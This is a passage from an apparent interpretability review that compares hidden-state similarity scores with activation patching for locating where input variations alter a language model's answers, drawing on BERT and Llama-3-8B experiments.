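Defenders of similarity scores can accept all of this and still point out that the scores take little compute, need no labelled data, and show where in a network to intervene.

Similarity scores take less computation than patching. Scoring every layer for 50 pairs of original and variant inputs takes 100 runs, one for each input. Patching 32 layers separately for the same pairs takes another 1,600 runs, each of which may produce a long answer. A researcher with hundreds of kinds of input change could use a similarity score to decide which ones to study more closely.

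Comparing hidden states needs no labels, but neither does checking whether a model gives the same answer to an original and its variant, which measures behaviour directly. Hidden states are therefore worth the extra trouble only if they reveal something that the available outputs don't. The best evidence that they can comes from the 100 copies of BERT, whose hidden states on ordinary sentences reflected differences in behaviour that appeared only on misleading sentences.

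The claim about location is the weakest of the three. Labiosa and colleagues recommend their score as a quick check to rule out early and middle layers before training an adapter. But they recommend the deepest layers whether changes grow or shrink in a model, so one could follow the advice without computing the score. In Llama-3-8B, the layer with the largest change would have been a misleading guide to the cause of an error, because patching worked best near the start. Similarly, most of the format-stable attention heads in the previous section were not the ones with the largest effect on answers.

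The layer where a difference first appears may be a better clue than the layer where it is largest. In Han and colleagues' experiments, predictions separated earlier when the answer became wrong, and patching in Llama-3-8B was most effective close to where the damage entered. A researcher could find the first layer at which harmful changes move the hidden states more than harmless changes of the same size, and start patching there.
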